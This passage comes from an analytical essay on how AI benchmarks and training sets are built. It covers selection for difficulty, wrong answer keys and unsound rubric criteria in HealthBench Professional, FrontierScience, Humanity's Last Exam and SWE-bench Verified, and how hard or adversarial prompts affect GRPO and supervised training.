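Even perfect reweighting would only recover the pool's mix of tasks, which includes red teaming. To estimate how a model does in ordinary clinical use, a reader would have to drop the red-teaming tasks and reweight the good-faith ones, which would require the pool counts for all four combinations of intent and difficulty. *InclusionMed* examined five benchmarks, including HealthBench Professional, and could identify a country for only a third of their tasks. Of the tasks with an identified country, 94% concerned the United States.

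### Difficult for whom

Physicians judged a conversation's difficulty by how OpenAI's models handled it. The enrichment therefore adds cases that those models handle poorly, which puts them at a disadvantage, much as the Hard subsets disadvantage the models used to select them.

The earlier example gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose an OpenAI model scores 30 on the difficult cases and 70 on the rest, which averages to 66 on the pool. A model from another developer also averages 66, but it has different weaknesses, so it scores 40 on the cases that OpenAI's model found difficult and 68.9 on the rest. On the benchmark, the OpenAI model gets 56 and the other model gets 58.8. The enrichment alone produces this 2.8-point lead, which is larger than the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 at launch.

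On its own, that bias would mean OpenAI's models are better than their scores in the table suggest, but other choices may favour them. The judge is an OpenAI model, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco cite earlier research in which judges preferred answers from their own model family. Their own results show at least that scores depend on the judge. When they cut their system's average reply from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, its score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as judge but fell from 67.7 to 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

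How a tester passes the conversation to the model can affect the score more than either bias. Some test software sends only the last user message, so a model may receive "give me a table" without the earlier messages that explain what the table is for. Sending the whole conversation raised TietAI's score by six to eight points, depending on which earlier version is used for comparison. Cruz and Rey-Blanco couldn't establish which method OpenAI had used. A comparison between developers is fair only if every model gets the same text.

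OpenAI's models also lead in the later results, where GPT-6 Astra is about 4 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On PhysicianBench, another team's benchmark in which models work inside electronic health records, Opus 5.5 completed 61% of the cases and Astra 46%. That could be a slight sign that OpenAI's benchmark favors its own models, but operating a records system is a different skill from answering a colleague's question. A more direct test would be to have physicians red-team a Claude or Gemini model in the same way and see whether the models' ranking changes.

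### The physicians keep reviewing

HealthBench Professional is a fixed set, but the physician review behind it continues. OpenAI stated in June 2026 that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and that a physician reviews a new one every few minutes. More than 260 physicians in 60 countries take part. They mark where a response misses context, sounds too confident or should send someone to a doctor sooner, and OpenAI says this feedback "becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria".

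This gives OpenAI an ongoing supply of new criteria drawn from recent models' failures, which one-time red-teaming can't provide. But the 700,000 figure counts reviews of responses, and OpenAI doesn't say how many became criteria or how many old criteria they replaced. The same feedback informs how ChatGPT responds, so OpenAI's models may come to reflect what these physicians consider a good answer before a benchmark tests them on it. A competitor's model would not have had that preparation, however good its medical answers.

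## Questions admitted only if current models fail them, and how many are flawed

HealthBench Professional includes many conversations that models handle well. Some other benchmarks are stricter and admit an expert's question only if current models attempt it and fail. Two examples are FrontierScience, which grades some of its questions by rubric, and Humanity's Last Exam, a much larger set of short-answer questions. Both are benchmarks for finished models, not training experiments.

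### Two admission tests

OpenAI's FrontierScience has two parts. For the Research part, 45 scientists wrote open-ended problems that a PhD researcher might meet and would need at least three to five hours to solve. Each problem has its own 10-point rubric. For the Olympiad part, 42 former medalists and team coaches wrote problems with a single short answer.

For *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), writers tried each draft problem on internal OpenAI models. If a model scored highly on a Research problem's rubric, they discarded the problem or changed it significantly. If a model solved an Olympiad problem, they had to rework it. At least two other experts then reviewed each Research problem with its rubric and worked solution, and the problem was kept only if the writer and reviewers agreed. The paper doesn't define a high score or report how many drafts the writers discarded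 because of the model tests.

Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, took questions from experts around the world. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that an automatic check ran frontier models on each question before submission. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. The rule for multiple-choice questions allowed for lucky guesses, though the paper states that rule in two different ways.

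| | FrontierScience Research | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get a question in | not reported | over 70,000 |
| Questions left for the final human selection | over 200 | about 13,000 |
| Questions published | 60 | 2,500 |
| Human review | two or more independent experts, then a joint review | graduate-level reviewers, then organizers and experts |

Of the 70,000 attempts to submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam, fewer than one in five produced a question that the models failed, and fewer than one in five of those questions made the final set. Authors could revise a question and try again, so there were fewer than 70,000 distinct questions. But the human review was shallow for questions this specialized, because reviewers didn't have to verify an author's solution if that would take more than five minutes.

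In OpenAI's first results, GPT-5.2 solved 77% of the Olympiad problems and 25% of the Research problems. OpenAI acknowledges that both parts involved some selection against its own models, and Wang and colleagues expect this to disadvantage those models. GPT-5.2 still led Gemini 3 Pro by one point on the Olympiad part, so its real lead may be larger.

The 77% is surprising because the writers had to rework any problem that a model solved. The models used for filtering were probably weaker than GPT-5.2, or had failed some problems by bad luck. Either way, current models could solve most of the Olympiad problems by the time OpenAI published the scores.

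The Research part has more headroom, but some of that comes from the scoring. An answer counts as a success only if it earns at least 7 of the 10 points, so the score doesn't distinguish a 6 from a 0 or a 7 from a 10. With only 60 problems, the 95% margin on a score of 25% could be as wide as ±11 points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tied at 25%, which is weak evidence that they are equally good at research.

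### How quickly the test ages

OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, even though questions were admitted only if models including o1 failed them. Lucky guesses and regression to the mean, which also affects the Hard subsets, can lift such a model's score a little above zero.

Newer models have scored much higher. *ReThinker* (2026) reports a score of about 25.4% for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. By February 2026, the best model on the public leaderboard had reached about 38%, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026). That is nearly five times what o1 scored a little over a year earlier.

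These figures may not all refer to the same questions. The full exam has 2,500 questions, some with images, while *ReThinker* describes it as 2,158 text-only questions, and its figure for Grok 4 could refer to either set. A model that scores 40% on the text-only questions and 20% on the other 342 gets

(2,158 × 40 + 342 × 20) ÷ 2,500 = 37.3% on the full exam

The 2.7-point difference is much smaller than the rise from 8% to 38%, but it could easily reverse the order of two models near the top of a leaderboard. A model that can't read images has no comparable full score.

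The leading model scores 38%, answering about 950 of the 2,500 questions correctly. None of these would pass the admission test if the organizers ran it again with that model. Removing them would leave a set that the model fails entirely, but that set would include nearly all the questions whose official answers are wrong.

### Why selecting on failure also selects errors

A model "fails" a question whenever its answer differs from the author's answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly fails, and the question passes the admission test.

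Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong answer key. The models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly and never match a wrong key. The test then admits 190 sound questions and all 50 flawed ones, so the error rate rises from 5% among submissions to 21% among admitted questions. If the models could answer 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 sound questions would get in, and more than half of the admitted questions would be flawed. As models improve, human reviewers therefore have to do more work to keep errors out.

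Question writers' incentives also make this worse. If the models keep solving a question, its writer can make it harder, or can make it ambiguous, obscure or subtly wrong, and the automatic check accepts all of these changes. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, traces the exam's errors to its selection rule.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. One of its AI agents for searching scientific literature compared each official answer with published research, and independent experts took part in the evaluation. Ríos reports that the research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts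 the share of wrong or misleading answers at about 29%.

Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in a subset covering health, biology and chemistry. The 18% is based on several experts' judgment of each question. If one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, the rate would be 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the dispute is therefore about how strong the evidence against an answer has to be. Several experts are more reliable than one, so 18% is probably closer to the truth for these subjects, though that is still a high rate.

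The 15.4% flaw rate could arise even if the question writers were careful. About 19% of attempts produced a question that the models failed. If the models failed every flawed question, and human review removed flawed and sound questions at the same rate, errors in only 2.9% of attempts (0.154 × 0.19) would produce the 15.4%. Reviewers probably removed flawed questions at a higher rate than sound ones, so the true error rate among attempts may be somewhat higher.

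Errors also limit the highest possible score. If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 84.6%. *ReThinker* reports that human experts score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with any of these audits.

By the same estimate, about 385 of the 2,500 questions (15.4%) are flawed. If the organizers repeated the admission test now, they would remove the 950 questions that the leading model answers correctly. The remaining 1,550 would still include nearly all the flawed ones, so the flawed share would rise to about 25%. If they repeated the test when the top score reached 70%, only 750 questions would remain, and about half of them would be flawed.

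### SWE-bench Verified: flaws found by looking at failures

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 2024 to screen out flawed problems, and did not require that models fail a problem for it to be included. This makes the benchmark a good check on whether errors collect among the items models fail. Each problem asks a model to fix a reported issue in an open-source Python project, and the fix passes if it satisfies hidden automated tests. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

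OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
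| Narrow tests, which reject correct fixes that differ in some detail | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check for things the problem never asked for | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem with narrow tests, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a problem with wide tests, the original code change fixed three issues in a mathematical function. The problem description includes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

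These 82 problems are 59.4% of the ones o3 struggled with, but 16.4% of the full set. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, so the overall rate may be higher. But o3 solved those consistently, which makes it unlikely that many have tests that reject correct fixes.

If no model could solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%, and it had risen by only six points in six months. A model could exceed 83.6% mostly by having information about what the hidden tests require. OpenAI found signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter required by the tests but missing from the problem description. The model had apparently memorized it from the project's release notes.

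So a flawed item can do more damage than reduce headroom. Near the ceiling, it rewards a model for having seen the answer.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. But frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it too.

### The same arithmetic for a rubric

Rubrics can have both kinds of flaw. Wang and colleagues print a chemistry problem from FrontierScience about how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel compound affects its properties, and which synthetic method makes this possible. The rubric gives a point for describing one process, in which a thiolate joins four units into a ring. Another criterion requires specific reactions with hydroxide and hydrazine. The problem mentions none of these chemicals. A specialist may well know which work the writer had in mind, but a chemist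 who correctly described another route could lose the point, just as the coding model did for using a different function name.

PRBench offers a rough idea of how common unsound criteria might be. Its reviewers agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, so suppose the other 6.1% are unsound. A reviewer can be mistaken too, so this is only a guess at the true rate. Suppose also that a model meets half of the unsound criteria, because some of them ask for things an answer would include anyway. The unsound share of the criteria it fails is then

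(0.061 × 0.5) ÷ (0.061 × 0.5 + 0.939 × share of sound criteria it fails)

| Sound criteria the model meets | All criteria it fails | Unsound share of those failures |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.6% | 8% |
| 80% | 21.8% | 14% |
| 90% | 12.4% | 25% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 39% |
| 99% | 4.0% | 76% |

The rubric is the same in every row, but failures mostly reflect real weaknesses when the model is weak and bad criteria when it is very strong. If a benchmark kept only the criteria its best model fails, 39% of them would be unsound at the 95% level.

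The 39% depends heavily on the guess that the model meets half of the unsound criteria. The figure falls to 21% if the model meets 80% of them and rises to 51% if it meets 20%. But the direction stays the same as long as the model meets unsound criteria less often than sound ones, which seems likely for a strong model.

Unsound criteria would also matter in training, because GRPO learns from the spread of scores within a group of answers. If all criteria have the same weight and the verdicts are independent, a criterion that each answer has a chance p of meeting contributes p × (1 − p) to the variance of the scores. An unsound criterion that half the answers meet contributes 0.25, the maximum, while a sound one that 95% of the answers meet contributes only 0.0475. At those rates, the 6.1% of criteria that are unsound produce about 25% of the variance, up from 6% when the policy met 60% of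 the sound criteria. The training signal would therefore become less trustworthy as the policy improved, even if the criteria stayed the same.

The pass mark of 7 points protects FrontierScience from scattered errors. If a rubric has ten one-point criteria with the same error rate, an answer that meets every sound criterion fails only if it loses four points to unsound ones. This happens about once in 6,400 problems if the errors are independent. But errors in one rubric often occur together. In the plasma physics problem that Wang and colleagues print, three one-point criteria depend on the same equation. If the expert had made a mistake in that equation, a correct answer could lose all three points and would have to earn every other point to pass. The protection also comes at the expense of distinguishing a 7 from a 10, which is the difference a rubric for strong models most needs to show.

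### What reviewers can do about it

More reviewers help, but reading a question along with its answer is a weak check. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 82 flawed problems remained. FrontierScience's reviewers also read the writer's solution, and a plausible solution can make a wrong step or another valid approach hard to notice.

A blind second solve is a stronger check. Another expert answers the question without seeing the key, and the two experts compare answers. Phan and colleagues came close to this when they recruited students to solve a sample of their exam questions in full. The audits of the exam found errors that the original review, with its five-minute limit, had missed. But one person's disagreement isn't enough to reject a question. In the health-focused subset, the share of questions judged flawed fell from 25% with one dissenting expert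 to 18% when several experts judged them, so more than a quarter of the single-expert objections didn't hold up.

To check a rubric, the second expert would write a full answer and have it graded. A low score would mean that either the answer or the rubric is poor, and going through the missed criteria one by one would usually show which. Wang and colleagues didn't test human experts on FrontierScience, so it's unclear whether another scientist in the same field would reach 7 points. The physicians' score of 43.7 on HealthBench Professional suggests that this is worth testing. Doing so once for all 60 Research problems, at three to five hours each, would take specialists about 180 to 300 hours.

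Other groups have repaired Humanity's Last Exam since its release. The Decoder reports that FutureHouse published a smaller, vetted version of the questions it audited. *HLE-Verified* (2026) covers more of the exam and contains verified questions, corrected questions, and a separate set of disputed questions for others to work on. Keeping the disputed questions separate is sensible because some are probably sound and very hard, and a demanding benchmark most needs to keep questions like these.

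When there isn't time to check every criterion, the ones a strong model fails are a good place to start. In the example above, a model that meets 95% of the sound criteria fails 7.7% of all criteria. Checking only those would find half of the unsound criteria, and 39% of the criteria checked would be unsound, compared with 6.1% in a random check. It would miss the other half because the model meets them, including any that reward false statements.

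## What happens when models are trained on hard or adversarial prompts

A question that every current model fails can still be useful in a benchmark, because a later model may solve it. In training, though, a model may learn nothing from the same question, and a training set full of such questions may make it worse at ordinary ones. The evidence comes from two older experiments that trained models on questions with labeled answers, and from newer ones that used reinforcement learning.

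### How selection changes the training mix

Suppose that requests of kind x make up a share p(x) of what users ask, and that whoever builds the training set keeps each one with probability a(x). The share of kind x among the training prompts is then

q(x) = p(x) × a(x) ÷ (sum of p × a over all kinds)

Selection skew is the difference between q and p, and it disappears if a is the same for every kind of request. The table shows an invented legal assistant whose developers mostly keep hard prompts.

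| Kind of request | Share in use (p) | Chance of being kept (a) | Share in training (q) | Change in score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60% | 5% | 14% | −4 |
| Intermediate | 30% | 30% | 43% | +4 |
| Very hard | 10% | 90% | 43% | +12 |

The average score rises by 6.3 points on the training mix and by exactly zero in use, because routine requests are 60% of use but only 14% of training. In general,

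gain on the training mix − gain in use = covariance of a with the gain ÷ average of a

so the training mix overstates the gain whenever developers mostly keep the kinds of request that improve most.

Selecting hard prompts changes how often each question comes up in training but not what a good answer to it is, which statisticians call covariate shift. A policy that could learn the best answer to each question separately would lose nothing, but a real policy uses the same parameters for all of them. If training on hard questions makes its answers longer, its answers to routine questions may get longer too, and a training set with few routine prompts does little to correct this.

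In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on format instructions that a program can check. Its score on a test of such instructions rose from 84.0 to 89.4, but its score on difficult open-ended prompts fell from 71.0 to 63.8. The reward changed along with the task, so the choice of prompts may not be the only cause.

Selecting for difficulty can also change the subject matter. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) kept only problems with a difficulty of at least 8.5 out of 10, which cut a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems to 5,399. The remaining problems lean toward topology and abstract algebra and away from standard calculus, so they are a poor mix for training a calculus tutor.

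### When the hardest prompts teach nothing

With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO learns from a group only if it contains at least one pass and one failure. For a policy that passes with probability r, the chance that eight independent answers form such a mixed group is

1 − r⁸ − (1 − r)⁸

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Answers generated per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 54 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
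| 25% | 90% | 9 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 95% | 34% | 24 |

At a pass rate of 2%, most groups of eight answers contain only failures and produce no update. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, with both passes and failures, but they don't reduce the number of answers needed per mixed group. With 32 answers in a group, the chance of a mixed group rises to 48%, which means an average of 67 answers for each one.

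Suppose the legal assistant passes 95% of routine requests, 50% of intermediate ones and 2% of very hard ones. The very hard requests then make up 43% of the training prompts but only 12% of the mixed groups. Selection has barely made training more efficient, since 54% of groups are mixed, compared with 51% if the developers had kept every prompt.

The formula leaves out two advantages of hard prompts. First, when only one answer in eight passes, its relative reward is +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so training strongly reinforces the rare success. On an easy prompt where only one answer in eight fails, the signs are reversed, and training mostly discourages that one bad answer. Second, hard prompts stay useful for longer. As the policy improves, their pass rate moves toward 50% (unless the answer key is wrong), while the pass rate on easy prompts moves toward 100%.

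Many developers therefore filter prompts by pass rate. *Act Wisely* (2026) sampled eight answers per prompt and kept only prompts with both successes and failures. Eight answers give only a rough estimate, though. A prompt with a true pass rate of 10% has a 43% chance of producing eight failures and being discarded under this rule. The training set for *V-Rubrics* (2026), which uses rubric rewards for questions about images, includes prompts that failed all eight times, and they make up 36.1% of its 50,248 examples.

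Pass rates also go out of date as the policy learns. The method in *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) picks prompts using past results, then rechecks them with the current policy. Most of the prompts that failed the second check were relatively easy, presumably because the policy had improved since the earlier results.

### What partial credit changes

A rubric can separate answers that would all fail a pass-or-fail test. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and each answer has an independent 30% chance of meeting each one. An answer would meet all ten about six times in a million, so the prompt would be useless under pass-or-fail scoring. With partial credit, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1, and eight answers would almost never all get the same score.

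*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) presents an expert-written set built with this in mind. Its public benchmark has 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria, about 21 per prompt, and a separate set of 1,000 prompts is for training. The strongest model meets every criterion on barely two fifths of the benchmark tasks, but a set can look much harder when only perfect answers count than when partial credit is given. A model that met each criterion independently 96% of the time would also get about 40% of the tasks fully right, yet its average partial-credit score would be 0.96, leaving little room for improvement. The strongest model's failures probably cluster in certain tasks, in which case it meets fewer than 96% of the criteria.

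The experts also set each task's difficulty by looking at frontier models' answers. The same task may be far harder for a smaller policy, and that policy's own pass rate is what matters for training.

Even with partial credit, if the policy can't meet any of a rubric's demanding criteria, its responses differ in score only on the easy ones, and it learns those. Scores can also become tied again. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *InfiMed-ORBIT* that rubric scores within a group often became identical quickly, and their method skips such groups.

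Some hard prompts are unanswerable. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues had a language model make vague questions more specific, the rewritten questions often cited guidelines or documents that don't exist. Every answer then failed, or the rubric ended up checking whether the model being trained refused to answer. They avoided this by basing each rewritten question on points from strong models' answers.

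### Two experiments with human question writers

Before rubric rewards became common, two research teams tested whether adversarial questions make better training data than ordinary ones. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomized experiment with 741 crowdworkers. Each worker was paid $0.75 to read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and write five questions whose answers appear in the text. Two groups of workers tried to write questions that a language model (BERT or ELECTRA) would answer incorrectly. They earned another $0.15 for each one it got wrong, so they could double their pay. The third group wrote questions without a model.

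The table shows how well a third model, RoBERTa, did after training on 11,300 questions of each kind. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference.

| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample of adversarial questions | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Earlier adversarial set, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
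| DROP, also adversarial | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary questions from the experiment | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| BioASQ | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions raised models' scores on adversarial tests but lowered them on other tests. The drop was larger for BERT, which scored significantly higher on 9 of 12 outside test sets when trained on ordinary questions instead, by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

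The random sample includes adversarial questions that failed to fool BERT, and training on it gave better scores in five of the seven rows. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT makes the selection stricter and shifts the mix of question types further. In sets of 1,130 questions each, Kaushik and colleagues counted the questions beginning with "when" and found 148 in the ordinary set, 103 in the random adversarial sample, and 50 among the questions that fooled BERT. The adversarial writers wrote fewer questions about dates, probably because BERT answered them well, and keeping only the successful questions roughly halved the number that remained. In the notation above, a(x) for "when" questions was about a third of the average.

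In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues thought adversarial collection might need more rounds. Workers read one of ten passages and wrote sentences that the passage either did or didn't imply. Three groups each wrote 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds. One group worked without a model, another against a fixed model, and the third against a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

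Experts wrote nearly 1,000 test sentences about the same passages without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary data gave the best accuracy. By the end, the model trained on the last group's data reached 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, so that model's accuracy was about 79%. People reached 93.2%. Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

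These results conflict less than they seem to. All of Wallace and colleagues' models, including the one they started from, did about equally well on two outside test sets. So even 20 rounds brought no clear benefit or obvious harm beyond the ten passages.

Retraining the model between rounds probably helped. Once the model handles one kind of trick, writers have to find another to earn their bonus, so each round selects for different sentences and the rounds together cover a wider range. The sentences collected this way were more varied. But data collected against the fixed model also beat ordinary data by the end, so retraining can't be the whole explanation. Wallace and colleagues also effectively mixed adversarial data with ordinary data, by keeping sentences that failed to fool the model and by starting from a model already trained on three large ordinary datasets.

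Both experiments used supervised learning, which trains the model on the right answer to every question, so the model can learn a lot even from questions it always gets wrong. GRPO trains only on the policy's own answers, so hard questions could easily be less useful there than these experiments suggest.

### Hard problems with pass-or-fail rewards

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye tested this with GRPO in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025). They estimated each problem's difficulty from five or ten answers the model gave before GRPO training, then trained separate versions on the easiest tenth of the problems, the middle tenth, the hardest tenth or a random tenth, with the same number of updates for each. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on grade-school mathematics and on a puzzle that involves tracking shuffled objects.

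| Task | Model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Mathematics | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Shuffled objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

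Training on the hardest tenth of the problems worked best every time, but in mathematics it beat training on a random tenth by only one to five points. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the easiest problems. The advantage was one point for Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model. It was larger on the shuffled-objects task, where a tenth of the training set was only about 12 problems. Pikus and colleagues also report better results on a much harder mathematics test, but that test has 15 questions, so the rise from 33.3% to 40.0% is one more correct answer.

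Their explanation agrees with the formula for mixed groups. In mathematics, 30% to 40% of updates had a mixed group when training used the hardest problems, compared with about 20% for random problems and 4% to 8% for the easiest. The formula also implies that their advice to "prioritize" examples the model struggles with works only when the model sometimes solves them. A current model sometimes solves many problems in the hardest tenth of a grade-school set, but it may never solve any in the hardest tenth of a set of research problems.

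In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that selects training problems by predicted difficulty. At each step, it draws 24 mathematics problems and uses the policy's internal state to predict the policy's chance of solving each one. The policy then trains on the six problems with predictions nearest 50%, plus two chosen at random. For the same number of generated tokens, this raised accuracy over standard GRPO by 1.7 points on a 0.6-billion-parameter model and by 0.8 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

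Singh and colleagues fixed their hypotheses in advance and reproduced both gains with new random seeds and new problems. They also predicted that the method would help only where the policy was likely to fail more than half of the candidate problems, and this held in five of six tests. So selecting by difficulty works, but the effect is small. Doubling the initial learning rate, which takes much less effort, brought standard GRPO within half a point of the method.

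### Difficulty filters with rubric rewards

InfiMed-ORBIT is the most direct test with rubrics. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical conversations, using rubrics that a language model wrote with physicians' criteria as examples. They measured how well the untrained model did on each conversation and removed the easier ones.

| Conversations kept | Number | Updates | Score on HealthBench Hard |
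|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 7.2 |
| All | 2,082 | 320 | 20.2 |
| Average pass rate up to 75% | 1,403 | 220 | 19.7 |
| Average pass rate up to 50% | 701 | 110 | 14.5 |

The moderate filter kept 96% of the gain with 31% fewer updates, which is a good tradeoff. The strict filter lost almost half the gain, even though the test was a hard subset, where training on harder conversations should have helped most. But each version made ten passes through its data, so the strict one got only a third as many updates. More passes might have made up some of the difference.

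Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried removing individual criteria that the untrained model met too often. With cutoffs of 75%, 50% and 25%, the scores were 19.9, 17.9 and 18.7. They write that this filter consistently improves performance, but all three scores are below the unfiltered version's 20.2. This is probably because a criterion met by 80% of answers still provides some signal. Removing it skews the reward toward the remaining criteria, so the policy can get worse on the removed one without lowering its reward.

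Adding conversations helped more than any of these filters. In the main training runs, which used a different judge, increasing the number of conversations from about 2,000 to 28,000 raised the HealthBench Hard score from 27.5 to 37.3.

Easier prompts can also teach skills that hard ones require. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 easier HealthBench conversations and tested it on the 1,000 in HealthBench Hard. Its score rose from 0.147 to 0.446 when a fixed judge graded its answers during training, and to 0.500, above GPT-5's 0.462, when it graded its own. GPT-4.1 graded all the test answers.

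Some of this gain may come from length, since the policy's answers grew to the maximum allowed and became less clear and concise. The result shows that a policy can improve a great deal on a hard subset without training on it. It doesn't show that easy conversations are better for training, because Ye and colleagues didn't train a version on hard ones. The easy conversations were also only relatively easy, since even o3 missed about a third of the points on them.

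QUBRIC, the method by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, keeps only prompts on which the policy's initial pass rate is between 20% and 50%. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a group of eight answers to such a prompt would include both passes and failures at least 83% of the time. Training on 8,000 of these prompts raised the score on difficult open-ended prompts from 71.0 to 76.5, while rubric training on the original questions lowered it to 68.6.

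The gains can't be attributed to the filter alone, because the method also rewrites the questions and their rubrics. The policy also improved more broadly. Its average on three outside tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning rose from 56.4 to 62.7, although these results come from single runs. Its score for following strict format instructions fell slightly, from 84.0 to 82.3.

### Mixing, reweighting and representative tests

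The simplest protection against selection skew is to add ordinary prompts to the hard ones. If they make up a share m of the training set, then

share of kind x = m × p(x) + (1 − m) × q(x)

so no kind of request can fall below m times its share in use. With m at 25%, routine requests in the legal example rise from 14% of training to 26%. Singh and colleagues' batches also contain 25% random problems.

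To test how much mixing datasets can help, Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 questions from an existing dataset to each training set and trained RoBERTa again.

| Test set | Fooled BERT, alone | Fooled BERT, mixed | Ordinary, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | 41.4 | 72.6 | 73.0 |
| Ordinary questions from the experiment | 67.9 | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 38.8 | 48.0 |

Mixing in questions from an older dataset almost completely restored performance on that dataset, but it did little for TriviaQA and made the model worse on the experiment's ordinary questions. Added prompts therefore need to cover all the tasks a developer cares about, and a convenient old dataset may not do that.

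In reinforcement learning, easy prompts can also help correct declines caused by training on hard ones. A routine prompt with a 98% pass rate produces a mixed group, with both passing and failing answers, only 15% of the time, so it usually has no effect. But if training on hard prompts lowers its pass rate to 80%, it produces mixed groups 83% of the time, and these start to correct the decline. The drawback is that the developer must generate and judge many answers that don't improve the model.

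Reweighting is meant to restore the original mix without new prompts by giving each kept prompt a weight of 1 ÷ a(x). In the legal example, a routine prompt gets a weight of 20 and a very hard one gets 1.1. The 143 routine prompts in a training set of 1,000 then make up 60% of the total weight, and the weighted set is only about as informative as 363 unweighted prompts.

Reweighting also undoes the emphasis on hard prompts, which was the reason for selecting them. If developers dropped a kind of request completely, as they might with a strict pass-rate cutoff, reweighting can't restore it. It doesn't help with tied groups either. Mixing will probably work better in most cases, though none of these experiments tried reweighting.

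A representative held-out set can reveal a loss in performance, though it can't prevent one. The developer has to draw the set at random before filtering the prompts. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) takes this approach, randomly splitting HealthBench into 4,000 conversations for training and 1,000 for testing, although HealthBench was itself selected partly for difficulty. Ye and colleagues' headline scores cover only HealthBench Hard, so they can't show whether the policy got worse at easier conversations.

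The average on a representative set can also hide losses, so the developer should score each kind of request separately. If the change in score varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points, a set of 1,000 legal requests measures the average change on its 600 routine ones to within 1.6 points, which is enough to detect the 4-point loss in the example. The margin on its 100 very hard requests is 3.9 points, so a separate hard subset would still be useful.

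## Experts rewriting criteria after reading model answers

When a rubric gives two answers the same score even though one is clearly better, someone has to read the answers and change the criteria, because new prompts don't help. Most of the evidence on such revisions comes from studies of how people and language models write rubrics, and little of it comes from benchmarks in use or from training runs.

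### Why criteria change once people read answers

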